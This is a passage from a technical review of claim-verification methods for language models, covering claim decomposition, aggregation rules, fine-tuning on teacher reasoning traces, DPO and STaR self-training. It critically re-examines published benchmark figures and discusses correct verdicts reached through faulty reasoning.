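| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.95 |

When a claim is split, more of the verifier's errors are refutations of supported claims. With four parts and 95% accuracy on each, the verifier wrongly refutes 19% of supported claims and misses 4% of claims with one false part. Its balanced accuracy is 89%, so a verifier that judged whole claims in one step with 90% accuracy would do better. These figures assume that the judgements are independent, but in practice they are not. A verifier that mistakes one person for another may get several parts wrong at once. If errors cluster in this way, the verifier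 will wrongly refute fewer supported claims than the table suggests.

The rule also weakens the link between a correct verdict and correct reasoning. The verifier must get every status right to accept a supported claim, but it can refute a claim with one false part even if some statuses are wrong. If such a claim has four parts and the verifier is 90% accurate on each, it refutes the claim 93% of the time but gets all four statuses right only 66% of the time, so about three in ten of its correct refutations contain a wrong status. In about 3% of cases, it accepts the false part, refutes a true one, and still reaches the right verdict. Training that rewards only the verdict would reinforce the traces with wrong statuses too.

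Some systems use a less strict rule. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) took the harmonic mean of the verifier's scores for the parts, because the lowest score is too sensitive to a single error. If three parts score 0.95, one scores 0.30 and the threshold is 0.5, the claim fails on its lowest score but passes on its harmonic mean of 0.62. The fourth score would have to fall to about 0.2 before the harmonic mean dropped below the threshold. Using the harmonic mean makes a supported claim less likely to fail because of one doubtful judgement, but it also passes some claims that contain a real error.

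Newsrooms may not want the strict rule. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) discusses an early tweet about the 2015 Germanwings crash, which said that a jet carrying 148 people had crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The plane was carrying 150, so one of the four sub-claims is false, yet the tweet has the label "true" because its main news was right. A verifier that checks whether a passage supports the whole claim should reject the tweet, but that answer would count as an error against the newsroom label.

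### When splitting helps and when it hurts

Hu, Long and Wang compared three ways of splitting, with several verifiers, on texts of different lengths. Two of their datasets were WiCE, whose claims average 34 tokens, and FELM, a set of ChatGPT answers that average 67. FActScore's method splits text into the smallest facts it can find, VeriScore's keeps only statements that someone could verify, and the third comes from the WiCE dataset. The results are balanced accuracies in per cent:

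| Dataset and verifier | Unsplit | VeriScore | WiCE method | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE, AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| WiCE, MiniCheck (7B) | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| FELM, MiniCheck (7B) | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| FELM, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

Splitting short claims mostly helped the weak verifier, AlignScore, and always hurt the strong one, MiniCheck. On the longer answers, two of the three splitting methods helped MiniCheck. FActScore split these answers into almost nine sub-claims each on average. When GPT-4o-mini checked the sub-claims, the share of supported answers that passed fell from 79% to 47%, roughly as expected from the arithmetic above. With MiniCheck, the same splits raised that share from 38% to 81%, because MiniCheck had rejected most of the supported answers when checking them whole.

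Hu and colleagues varied length more systematically by joining one to nine single-sentence claims into each text and having GPT-4o split the text into a set number of parts. For one-sentence texts, the F1 score was 0.94 without splitting and 0.85 with nine parts. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six parts, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. The best number of parts never exceeded the number of sentences in the text.

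They explain this as a trade-off. Splitting pays when

A(parts) × (1 − E) > A(whole) × (1 − e),

where *A* is the verifier's accuracy on text of that complexity, *E* is the error that splitting and searching for evidence add, and *e* is the search error for the unsplit claim. If accuracy is 80% on whole claims and 90% on parts, and searching adds no error, splitting pays only if it introduces errors in fewer than 11% of cases. The formula fits the pattern, but Hu and colleagues did not measure *E*. Their pipeline also ran a new search for every sub-claim, so some of the harm may come from bad search results, which a verifier with a fixed passage would avoid.

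*DecomposeRL* tested eight earlier decomposition methods on fixed passages, using the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for all of them. When asked only for a verdict, the model averaged 83.7% balanced accuracy on nine datasets. All eight methods scored lower, between 75.2% and 81.9%. On two harder collections, CoverBench and LLM-AggreFact, the verdict-only prompt scored 63.7%. Four of the eight methods beat that score, but none reached the 68.5% that the model achieved with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

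After reinforcement learning, DecomposeRL's own question format scored 86.3% and 69.8%. Training can evidently make decomposition work better than prompting does. It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from the questions, because the main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same claims to reason without questions.

Akhter and colleagues looked at what the verifier receives along with the sub-claims. They split 399 complex tweets about breaking news into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators labelled each sub-claim and marked the sentences in news articles that bore on it. Qwen3-14B then judged the tweets as true or false under different conditions, without any further training:

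| What the model received | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsplit claim, all evidence | 56.4 | 60.7 |
| Sub-claims without labels, all evidence repeated for each | 58.1 | 62.6 |
| Sub-claims with human labels, all evidence repeated for each | 58.7 | 61.2 |
| Sub-claims without labels, matched evidence | 54.9 | 62.2 |
| Sub-claims with human labels, matched evidence | 62.7 | 65.6 |
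| Sub-claims with predicted labels, matched evidence | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| Sub-claims with predicted labels, all evidence repeated for each | 43.4 | 44.1 |

The clearest gain required both human labels and evidence that humans had matched to each sub-claim. Even then, macro-F1 rose by only about six points, although the model had the right answer for every sub-claim. One likely reason is that the overall labels don't always follow from the sub-claim labels, as with the Germanwings tweet.

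The bottom row is the closest to real use, where nobody has labelled the parts or sorted the evidence, and there the model did worse than a coin toss. The same sub-claims and evidence without labels gave 58.1, so the drop came from including another model run's mistaken labels in the prompt, not from splitting alone. On a larger dataset, MMM-Fact, splitting lowered macro-F1 from 75.5 to 68.8 even without labels.

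These results are relevant to STRIVE's layout, in which the model writes a status for each part as it goes. Each status is a predicted label, and a wrong one stays in the model's context as it writes the rest. The model also tries to match evidence to sub-claims itself, by citing E1 and E2, whereas Akhter and colleagues had people do this.

Akhter and colleagues also conclude that it is safer for a verifier to leave a part "unverified" than to guess. Their evidence is a small graph-based network that left 35% of sub-claims unverified, compared with 16% for Qwen. The network was much worse than Qwen at labelling sub-claims (macro-F1 of 46 against 57), but with matched evidence its labels led to almost the same result on whole claims (58.4 against 59.6). The advice is plausible, but the network's result had a standard deviation of 12 points across runs. The network also detected only 4% of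 false sub-claims, so leaving parts unverified kept true claims from being rejected partly because it let false ones through as well.

### What gets lost in the split

Hu and colleagues examined cases where splitting a claim had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. One claim was that French authorities cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistani citizens and deported 118 people because of Imran Khan's criticism of President Macron. The split produced one sub-claim about the visas and one about the deportations, but left out the reason. A passage that confirmed both numbers but gave a different reason would support both sub-claims, and the verifier would wrongly accept the original claim.

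Other splits lose context that a sub-claim needs. For example, one split of a sentence about the discovery of the tuberculosis bacterium produced the sub-claim "The bacterium was discovered by Robert Koch," which doesn't identify the bacterium. Unresolved pronouns cause the same problem. It is worst when a separate verifier sees only the sub-claim, because a model that writes its sub-claims and verdict in one trace can still look back at the original sentence.

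The splitting model can also correct the claim without being asked to. Given the false claim that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, one model stated in four sub-claims that they did not. All four are true, so a verifier could approve every part of a false claim. Some of these errors can be fixed. When Hu and colleagues prompted a model to look for them and rewrite the split, balanced accuracy on FELM with FActScore's method rose from 57.9% to 67.0%.

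A question written to check a claim can assume that part of the claim is true. Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, use the claim that a Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928. A model might generate the question "Which Bollywood movie won?", which assumes that one did and that there was an Oscar that year, though the first ceremony was in 1929. Their method rewrites the question as a chain: was there an Oscar in 1928, if so did a Bollywood movie win it, and if so which one? A reasoning model then reads the questions with the evidence and gives a verdict.

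They tested this with three differently worded prompts on WiCE and on BioNLI, a set of biomedical claims. The figures are balanced accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset and prompt | No questions | Questions | Questions without presuppositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioNLI, first prompt | 72.3 | 76.7 | 77.7 |
| BioNLI, second prompt | 73.7 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| BioNLI, MiniCheck's prompt | 77.6 | 78.0 | 78.3 |
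| WiCE, first prompt | 73.4 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| WiCE, second prompt | 76.4 | 79.3 | 79.0 |
| WiCE, MiniCheck's prompt | 80.7 | 81.7 | 82.3 |

Asking questions produced most of the gain. Removing the presuppositions changed the result by between −1.8 and +1.0 points. On WiCE it lowered accuracy with two of the three prompts, so Roy Dipta and Ferraro's claim that it helps consistently is too strong. The questions helped most with the prompts that had done worst without them, which suggests that they partly make up for a poor prompt.

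Accuracy often fell when a model also wrote out answers to the questions before giving its verdict. Roy Dipta and Ferraro suspect that wrong answers misled the verifier, which would fit the effect of wrong labels in Akhter and colleagues' experiment. In *DecomposeRL*, also with Roy Dipta as first author, the model writes out its answers, but training scores them for correctness.

A sub-question can also require more of the passage than the claim does. Take the claim that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A model that asks "Does the passage state Harrison's age?" will correctly answer no, and under the usual rule the claim is then judged refuted even though the passage supports it. Asking for his date of birth and the album's release date would have given the right verdict. The fourth criterion of Ye and colleagues is meant for such cases and lets the model infer what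 the passage does not state.

### Training a decomposer to suit its verifier

The best size for a part depends on the verifier, which suggests using the verifier's results to train the model that splits the claim. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) trained a policy, called DyDecomp, that decides whether to split the current list of sub-claims further. The policy's reward is based on the verifier's confidence. Training does not change the model that writes the sub-claims.

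Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained the model that writes the sub-claims. Their decomposer, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, receives one sentence with the two sentences on either side of it and the question that prompted the text. It then works through four steps:

1. Find the part of the sentence that somebody could verify.
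2. Rewrite that part so that it makes sense on its own, with its pronouns resolved.
3. List any relations that must survive the split, such as cause, time or comparison.
4. Write the sub-claims.

The second and third steps address the vague "bacterium" and the missing "because". The decomposer first learned the format from 13,700 examples written by a much larger Llama model. It was then trained with GRPO on 2,300 more examples, using a reward that adds three equally weighted terms, each between 0 and 1.

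**Format.** The output gets partial credit for each formatting requirement it meets, such as a readable list of sub-claims.

**Verifier.** MiniCheck's seven-billion-parameter version scores each sub-claim against retrieved evidence. If *p̄* is the geometric mean of these scores and *ℓ* is the sentence's label (1 for supported, 0 for not), the reward is

1 − (p̄ − ℓ)².

With scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, *p̄* is 0.69. The reward is 0.90 if the sentence is supported and 0.53 if it is not. Under the strict rule with a threshold of 0.5, the score of 0.4 would be enough to classify the whole sentence as unsupported, and the reward would be either 0 or 1.

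A judge model uses a checklist to assess each sub-claim. The checklist includes whether the sub-claim makes one verifiable statement, keeps the necessary qualifiers, names its entities and adds nothing to the original claim.

Magomere and colleagues tested the decomposer in six settings. Four use sentences or short spans from biographies by ChatGPT and Perplexity, and two use whole answers, from FELM and from BingChat, a set of answers by Microsoft's chatbot. The averages are:

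| Decomposer | Reported macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy | Sub-claims per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt, Llama 8B | 65.5 | 64.3 | 22.9 |
| DyDecomp, Llama 70B | 65.9 | 64.7 | 1.7 |
| VeriScore prompt, Llama 8B | 69.8 | 69.6 | 8.3 |
| Four-step prompt, Llama 8B, untrained | 69.2 | 68.5 | 7.8 |
| Four-step prompt, Llama 405B, untrained | 71.1 | 70.5 | 8.7 |
| Trained decomposer, Llama 8B | 71.75 | 71.4 | 8.1 |

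The small trained model did slightly better than an untrained one fifty times its size. The headline figure of 71.75% needs correcting, because at least some of the scores behind these averages are not macro-F1. On BingChat, DyDecomp has a reported score of 67.6, although it recognised only 8% of unsupported answers. With recall that low, its F1 on that label cannot exceed 15, and its macro-F1 cannot exceed 56. The reported score is consistent with F1 on supported answers alone. The trained model also ranks first on balanced accuracy, which does not have this problem.

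The gain over the untrained prompt came entirely from the biographies, which resemble the data used for reinforcement learning. On the biographies, the reported F1 rose by between 2.0 and 7.5 points in all four settings. On FELM and BingChat, F1 fell by about one point, and balanced accuracy stayed near 56%, barely better than guessing. Hu and colleagues had obtained 56.8% on FELM with the same verifier and no splitting.

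Magomere and colleagues also trained the decomposer with only the format and verifier rewards, leaving out the checklist and the teacher's examples. It then wrote fewer sub-claims, 1.5 per sentence instead of 2.0 in one of the biography settings. Its F1 in that setting rose from 67.5 to 72.7, but on FELM it fell from 68.6 to 64.9. Training on the verifier's approval alone had fitted the decomposer to one verifier and one kind of text. The full training carried over better. With a different verifier, ClearCheck, the fully trained decomposer had a higher balanced accuracy than the untrained one in four of the six settings.

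In this kind of pipeline, the verdict must depend on the sub-claims, because they are the only parts of the claim the verifier receives, and a formula combines its scores. A reader can therefore see which sub-claim made the claim fail. But MiniCheck scores each sub-claim without giving any reasoning, so the reader cannot see why that sub-claim failed.

### Copying claims word for word

Rewriting a sentence so that it stands alone may change its meaning. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) presents HallDetect, a system that instead prompts a language model to copy claims exactly as they stand, even if they look wrong or contradictory. This guards against silent corrections like the one that turned the World Bank claim into its opposite.

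HallDetect uses an existing entailment classifier, with no new training, to compare each claim with the source, both whole and cut into 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces. A claim's score is the highest probability of support from any piece minus the highest probability of contradiction from any piece. If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect flags the whole response.

In the paper's worked example, the source reports that a city council approved a transit plan, Mayor Ortiz said it would shorten commutes, and a council member voted against it. The response makes three claims: the council approved a $4.2 million plan, Ortiz opposed it, and the new stations will have underground parking. With illustrative probabilities, the claim about the plan scores 0.93 − 0.04 = 0.89. The claim about Ortiz scores 0.18 − 0.86 = −0.68, with the mayor's statement as the contradicting sentence. The parking claim, which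 the source never mentions, scores 0.06 − 0.21 = −0.15. A reviewer can go straight to the two failed claims and the sentences that counted against them.

On a set of news summaries, the same classifier applied to whole documents caught 52% of the unfaithful summaries, and 83% of the summaries it flagged were unfaithful. HallDetect caught between 96% and 100%, depending on the model that extracted the claims, but only 58% to 64% of the summaries it flagged were unfaithful. This pattern is expected when one refuted part is enough to flag a whole summary. However, HallDetect also splits the source, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference comes from splitting the response.

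When the extraction step copies a sentence, it can separate a pronoun from the name it refers to, and the classifier may then report a contradiction that isn't there. Oukelmoun and colleagues name pronouns as the step's main weakness. The prompt asks for standalone sentences but forbids rephrasing, and a sentence that begins with "She" can't be made standalone without rephrasing it. Magomere and colleagues' decomposer would replace the pronoun with a name, but it might choose the wrong one.

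## Supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning

A small model tends to fill in a layout such as STRIVE's blocks badly when only prompted to. Many projects therefore start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the small model (the student) learns from a teacher's traces.

### From the teacher's traces to a trained student

Rao and colleagues followed the basic recipe when they trained ThinknCheck:

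1. They took the 30,400 claims in the development split of LLM-AggreFact, the part of the benchmark meant for tuning rather than testing. GPT-4o-mini received each claim with its passage and wrote a short step-by-step account followed by YES or NO.
2. They discarded every trace whose verdict differed from the human label, which left 24,100.
3. They put the remaining examples into a fixed format, with one pair of markers around the reasoning and another around the verdict, so that a program can find the verdict.
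4. They set a fifth of the examples aside and fine-tuned a Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters on the rest, going through them once.
5. The trained model wrote a trace and a verdict for each test claim. It drew each token at random according to the model's probabilities (a temperature of 1.0), with the least likely tokens excluded.

Two techniques reduce the computing resources needed for training. The model stores each parameter in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. Training also uses LoRA, which leaves these parameters unchanged and learns a correction *BA* to each large matrix *W* in the model, so that *W* becomes *W* + *BA*. *B* has only 64 columns and *A* only 64 rows, so they contain far fewer numbers than *W*.

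The filter in the second step removed 21% of the examples. Rao and colleagues read 100 of the surviving traces and found them accurate, but they did not look into why the teacher disagreed with the labels so often. Si and colleagues point out that this filter can leave too many easy examples, and added two more filters. Their teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, writes a trace, then a separate explanation for the user, then the verdict. The first added filter keeps an example only if the explanation raises the probability that the untrained student gives to the correct label. The second puts similar examples into groups and uses the central example of each group as a probe. It keeps a candidate only if showing it to the student makes the correct label more probable on at least half of the probes.

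Together, the three filters cut the data from 52,000 examples to 28,000. Without the label filter, the finished model's macro-F1 fell from 86.4 to 83.5. The drop was 0.6 points without the explanation filter and 1.4 points without the diversity filter. These scores were measured after a later stage of reinforcement learning, so they don't isolate the filters' effect on fine-tuning.

Another option is to filter traces by their steps. *VeriCoT* (2025) checks whether the steps of a trace are logically consistent. Fine-tuning on traces that passed gave about 3% better final accuracy than fine-tuning on randomly chosen ones. The paper attributes this to more of the passing traces having correct answers, so the result doesn't show that sound steps help when comparing only traces with correct answers.

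### What the loss counts

For one example, training lowers the loss

L(θ) = − Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | p, c, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) − log P(v | p, c, t).

θ stands for the parameters that training adjusts, and P for the probabilities the student assigns with those parameters. The tokens of the trace are t₁, t₂ and so on, *i* runs over all of them, and the verdict *v* is a single token. Each term is large if the student assigns a low probability to the teacher's next token.

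Most of the terms in the loss come from the trace. In the Harrison example, 27 words of reasoning precede a one-word verdict. If every word were a token, the verdict would account for one term in 28, and its share would be smaller with a longer trace.

The verdict's loss term is also usually small. Many traces end with a sentence such as "Thus, the claim is supported", which makes the verdict that follows easy to predict. A student that gives the right verdict a probability of 0.99 at that point has a loss of 0.01 on it, while a verdict-only student that gives it 0.6 has a loss of 0.51. A reasoning student's verdict is therefore determined somewhere in the trace, and the loss weights the word that determines it the same as any other word.

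### ThinknCheck's results

Rao and colleagues compared ThinknCheck with a version that they trained on the same claims without the traces. They also tested the original model, once with a request for a verdict and once with a request to think step by step. The figures are balanced accuracies in per cent, except for GSMClaims, where they are plain accuracies:

| Model | GSMClaims | SciFact | LLM-AggreFact |
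|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (1B), verdict only | – | – | 55.7 |
| Original model (1B), asked to reason | – | – | 51.4 |
| Trained without traces (1B) | 49.4 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| ThinknCheck (1B) | 52.2 | 64.7 | 78.1 |
| ThinknCheck-Science (1B) | 61.0 | 66.4 | 79.2 |
| MiniCheck (7B), verdict only | 51.3 | 50.0 | 77.4 |

Rao and colleagues made GSMClaims, a test of arithmetic, from school mathematics problems. GPT-4o turned each problem into a passage and two claims, one with the right answer and one with a plausible wrong answer. In one example, the claim is that Janet makes $18 a day at the farmers' market, and the verifier has to calculate her earnings from the passage. Half of the 2,634 claims are supported, so guessing scores 50%, and ThinknCheck scores only slightly higher.

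The training traces are a likely reason. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, sorted them by the kind of reasoning they contain. By far the most common kind is finding words in the passage that match the claim. Step-by-step checking appears in at most about 0.9% of the examples in any of the datasets. A student model that imitates these traces therefore gets plenty of practice in quoting the right sentence but hardly any in calculation.

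ThinknCheck-Science adds 614 examples from SciFact and 398 from GSMClaims to the training data. The largest gain is on GSMClaims, where it reaches 61.0% accuracy, but Rao and colleagues do not say whether they removed the 398 training claims from the test set. If they didn't, and the model got all 398 right but did no better than ThinknCheck on the rest, its accuracy would be 59.4%. This worst case is unlikely, because a model seldom memorises everything in one pass, but it would account for most of the gain.

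### How much of the gain comes from reasoning

ThinknCheck and the model without traces use the same claims, base model and training settings, but differ by 20.6 points on LLM-AggreFact. Rao and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is essential. They also take the 21.7% on SciFact as confirmation that reasoning makes a verifier generalise to new material.

That second figure is too low to support the conclusion. A model that has learned nothing useful should score about 50%. If this one gave a readable verdict every time, reversing its verdicts would give a score of 78.3%, well above ThinknCheck's. Swapped labels could produce such a low score, and so could counting unreadable outputs as errors. For the second explanation to hold, 57% of the outputs would have to be unreadable if the readable verdicts were no better than guesses. The same model scored 49.4% on GSMClaims, so the fault did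 not affect every test equally.

MiniCheck's 50.0% on SciFact also looks odd, because a model that always gives the same verdict would get exactly that score. In *DecomposeRL*, the same verifier scores 83.0% on PubMedClaim, a set of biomedical claims, and 76.3% on PubHealth. ThinknCheck's 14.7-point lead on SciFact may therefore be partly due to how MiniCheck was run.

The 57.5% on LLM-AggreFact is low for a trained classifier. Training on about 19,000 labelled claims from the benchmark's own development split had raised the original model's score by only 1.8 points. Other verdict-only models of this size or smaller do much better. On the first version of LLM-AggreFact, *MiniCheck* reports 74.7% for a model with 770 million parameters, and 72.6% and 72.7% for two with 355 million. The largest of these scored only 59.9% when trained on ANLI examples alone. Adding the 14,000 synthetic examples,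 which contained no reasoning traces, raised its score by almost 15 points. These models have different base models from ThinknCheck, so they don't show what Gemma would have achieved, but they show that a small verifier can pass 70% without writing out its reasoning.

Using the same settings for both versions may have disadvantaged the one without traces. It had one informative token to learn from per claim, whereas ThinknCheck had a whole trace, so it may have needed more passes through the data or a different learning rate. The class weights Rao and colleagues used in their reinforcement-learning runs imply that the labels were also uneven, with about 79% of the training claims supported. This imbalance pushes an uncertain classifier towards "supported".

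Random decoding can lower accuracy further. Suppose a verdict-only model gives "supported" a probability of 0.8 on every supported claim and 0.4 on every unsupported one. Always taking the more probable verdict would give a balanced accuracy of 100%. Drawing the verdict at random would get 80% of the supported claims and 60% of the unsupported ones right, for a balanced accuracy of 70%. By the time a reasoning model reaches its verdict, it gives one option nearly all the probability, so drawing the verdict at random lowers accuracy little, although a bad draw earlier in the trace can still lead to the wrong verdict.

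Rao and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant. Their test resamples the claims in the benchmark, so it measures how much the scores depend on which claims were included. It can't detect a badly chosen training setting or measure how much a second training run would differ from the first.

In other comparisons, the benefit of reasoning was a few points. Si and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model and got a macro-F1 of 79.1 with verdicts alone and 82.6 with reasoning traces, before any reinforcement learning. The first model was trained on all 52,000 examples and the second on a filtered selection, so some of the 3.5-point difference may come from the filtering. In *DecomposeRL*, asking an untrained seven-billion-parameter model to reason raised its score on LLM-AggreFact from 74.9% to 77.2%, but its average on nine other datasets fell from 83.7%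 to 83.3%. Reasoning probably does help ThinknCheck, but 20.6 points is a poor estimate of the benefit.

ThinknCheck leads the much larger MiniCheck by 0.7 points, but it trained on the benchmark's development split, while MiniCheck trained on synthetic data and ANLI. When Ye and colleagues left out the training examples derived from LLM-AggreFact's development split, their own small verifier's score on the benchmark fell from 71.3% to 62.1%. Part of that drop reflects the smaller training set, because leaving out the examples from a different benchmark also lowered the score by 4.6 points. The rest of the drop is still several times ThinknCheck's lead.

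### Training on the student's mistakes

Ye and colleagues added a second stage in which the student learns from its own errors. Their students are two copies of the 600-million-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B, and the teacher is a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family. One copy learns from about 70,000 sentences to split claims into facts. It does this almost as well as the teacher, since using the teacher's facts instead changes the final score by less than a point. The other copy learns to check each fact.

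Most facts in the source data are supported, so the checker needs examples of unsupported facts. Ye and colleagues had a language model alter facts to break one of their four criteria. The model could swap the subject or object, change or add a detail, or change or negate the verb. For instance, a swap might credit another artist with the Beatles album sleeve that, in one of their example facts, Sir Peter Blake designed. The teacher then wrote a trace for each fact, and the student learned to reproduce it. The training set has 32,461 examples, of which 34% are supported, compared with about 79% for ThinknCheck.

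For the second stage, Ye and colleagues kept only the cases that the student got wrong and the teacher got right. The teacher's output becomes the preferred one, y₁, and the student's own output the rejected one, y₀. Training then uses DPO with the loss

L = − log σ(β [s(y₁) − s(y₀)]),

where *s* is the log probability that the student gives to an output, β is a constant and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 if both outputs are equally probable and falls as the teacher's becomes more probable. (The original DPO formula measures these log probabilities relative to the model's values before this stage, a correction that Ye and colleagues' formula leaves out.) The learning rate is a thousandth of the rate in the first stage, to preserve what the student has already learned.

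The balanced accuracies below include FacTax-Benchmark, a collection of news and dialogue summaries:

| Model | LLM-AggreFact | FacTax-Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B before training | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| After SFT | 71.3 | 67.2 |
| After SFT and DPO | 73.6 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, prompted | 76.3 | 78.0 |

The paper's main table gives an average of 64.8 for FacTax-Benchmark after SFT, but the nine scores in that row average 67.2, which is also the figure in a later table. With the corrected average, DPO adds 5.4 points instead of 7.8. SummEval, one of the nine datasets, rose from 69.3% to 88.3% and accounts for 2.1 of those 5.4 points.

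SFT thus produced most of the improvement on both benchmarks. The smaller gain from DPO is harder to interpret because Ye and colleagues report no run that continued SFT on the teacher's answers to the same difficult cases. The gain may have come from the contrast between the two outputs in each pair or just from more training on difficult cases. One output in each pair comes from the teacher and the other from the student, so DPO may also have taught the student some of the teacher's style. *VeriCoT* avoids this by pairing two attempts by the same model at the same problem, one that passes the method's logic check and one that fails it. DPO on these pairs raised the share of traces that pass by 4.3 percentage points, from about 23% to 28%.

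Ye and colleagues did not train a student without traces, but existing verdict-only classifiers offer a rough comparison. On LLM-AggreFact, FactCG (0.4 billion parameters) scores 75.6% and the 770-million-parameter version of MiniCheck scores 75.0%, both slightly ahead of the student. On FacTax-Benchmark, the student leads by more than five points when the classifiers use the standard threshold of 0.5. Tuning the threshold raises FactCG to 71.0% and MiniCheck to 74.8%, which puts the student between them. At this size, traces are useful more for showing a reader which fact failed and why than for improving accuracy.

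### What a student learns by imitation

Fine-tuning on traces reliably teaches a model a format, and *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) uses it almost only for that. Its first stage fine-tunes a model on synthetic traces with a fixed layout, so that a program can find each intermediate statement by its position. Later reinforcement learning trains the model to make those statements correct.

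Imitation can also teach some substance. In Ye and colleagues' example about the Beatles sleeve, the trained student goes through the teacher's questions in the same order and quotes the same sentence from the article as evidence. The order is format, but finding that sentence in a long article is part of checking a claim.

The training data can't show whether the student uses the trace it writes to reach its verdict. One student might work through the passage in its trace and take the verdict from the result. Another might reach the verdict directly from the passage and write a trace in the teacher's style to match. The trace, the verdict and the human label agree in every example that passes the filter, so both students can predict every token equally well and have the same loss. Only an example whose trace points to the wrong verdict could distinguish them, and the filter has removed those.

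Keeping the discarded examples would be an imperfect remedy. If they kept the teacher's wrong verdicts, the student would learn to follow its trace but would also learn the teacher's mistakes. Replacing those verdicts with the human labels would teach the student to overrule its trace. The same uncertainty applies to the teacher's traces, because GPT-4o-mini may not have reached its verdicts the way they describe.

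An example from Rao and Callison-Burch shows how little the text of a trace reveals about what led to the verdict. They trained a one-billion-parameter verifier on the same traces and gave it a passage stating that water boils at 212°F, with the claim that it boils at 100°C. MiniCheck rejected the claim. The small verifier accepted it, and Rao and Callison-Burch present its trace as a case where reasoning succeeds and word matching fails. In the trace, the verifier first equates 100°C with 100°F, then with 212°F, and concludes that the passage supports the claim. It may have corrected its mistake partway through. It may equally have learned in earlier training that water boils at 100°C, and would then have reached the same verdict without converting anything.

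## Self-training from correct verdicts

A model can also learn from traces it wrote itself. Self-training needs claims with known labels but no teacher, and the model trains only on its traces whose verdicts match the labels.

### The loop in STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, introduced the method that later work on verifiers adapted. Each round has four steps:

1. After seeing a few worked examples, the model writes a trace and an answer for every question in the training set.
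2. A filter keeps the traces that end in the right answer.
3. For each question that the model got wrong, it tries again with the right answer in the prompt as a hint. If the new trace ends in that answer, it joins the training set without the hint, as if the model had reached the answer unaided.
4. Fine-tuning on the collected traces starts from the original model, not from the latest version, to avoid overfitting.

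The resulting model writes the traces for the next round, and the rounds continue until accuracy levels off. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, each with five possible answers, a six-billion-parameter model reached 72.5% accuracy this way, compared with 60.0% when the same model was trained to give only the answer.

Because the filter depends only on the answer, some poor reasoning gets through. In one example, a squirrel has run up to its home, and the question is where a small dog is likely to be barking. The model reasons that squirrels are not small dogs and correctly answers "tree". With five options, a random guess is right a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues warned that tasks with only two possible answers would yield many poor reasoning traces, and they left open how to filter them out.

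### How faulty traces pass the filter

Suppose that 60% of a model's traces are sound and always end in the right answer, while the other 40% are faulty. If a faulty trace matches the label with probability *h*, the share of faulty traces among those the filter keeps is

0.4*h* / (0.6 + 0.4*h*).

| Possible answers | Chance that a faulty trace matches (*h*) | Faulty share of kept traces |
|---|---|---|
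| Two labels | 50% | 25% |
| Three labels | 33% | 18% |
| Five options | 20% | 12% |
| A number | 1% | under 1% |

Harder claims make this worse. If only 30% of the traces are sound, more than half of those that pass a two-label filter are faulty.

The faulty traces may also mostly have the same verdict. A verifier that overlooks a piece of evidence will tend to answer "refuted". If every faulty trace ends this way and half the claims are refuted, the overall faulty share after filtering is still 25%, but the filter removes every faulty trace for the supported claims and none for the refuted ones. The model then trains on sound examples of accepting a claim, but 40% of its examples of refuting one are faulty.

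Sampling more traces until one reaches the correct verdict doesn't help either. A model that guesses between two labels has a 99.6% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more traces with more randomness produced more correct answers from wrong reasoning and led to worse models.

Two studies have measured the problem in models that choose the better of two responses to a prompt, a task that also has two possible verdicts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with human ones and found flawed critiques behind 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 44% of those by a specialised seven-billion-parameter model. Such mismatches were very rare on mathematics problems. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found rates from 5.6% for Gemini 3 Pro to 59.0%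 for RRM-32B, a specialised model. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference critiques and judged the matches, which probably lowered its own rate.

Both studies count a critique as flawed if it misses the main reasons in the reference, even if everything in it is true. Their rates therefore don't transfer directly to claim verification, but they make the 25% in the example look realistic. Training on verdicts alone may not lower these rates. When Lai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a 14-billion-parameter model only for correct verdicts, its accuracy on one dataset rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but so did the share of its correct verdicts that came with flawed critiques, from 40.0% to 46.9%. That share did not rise for an eight-billion-parameter model on the same dataset.

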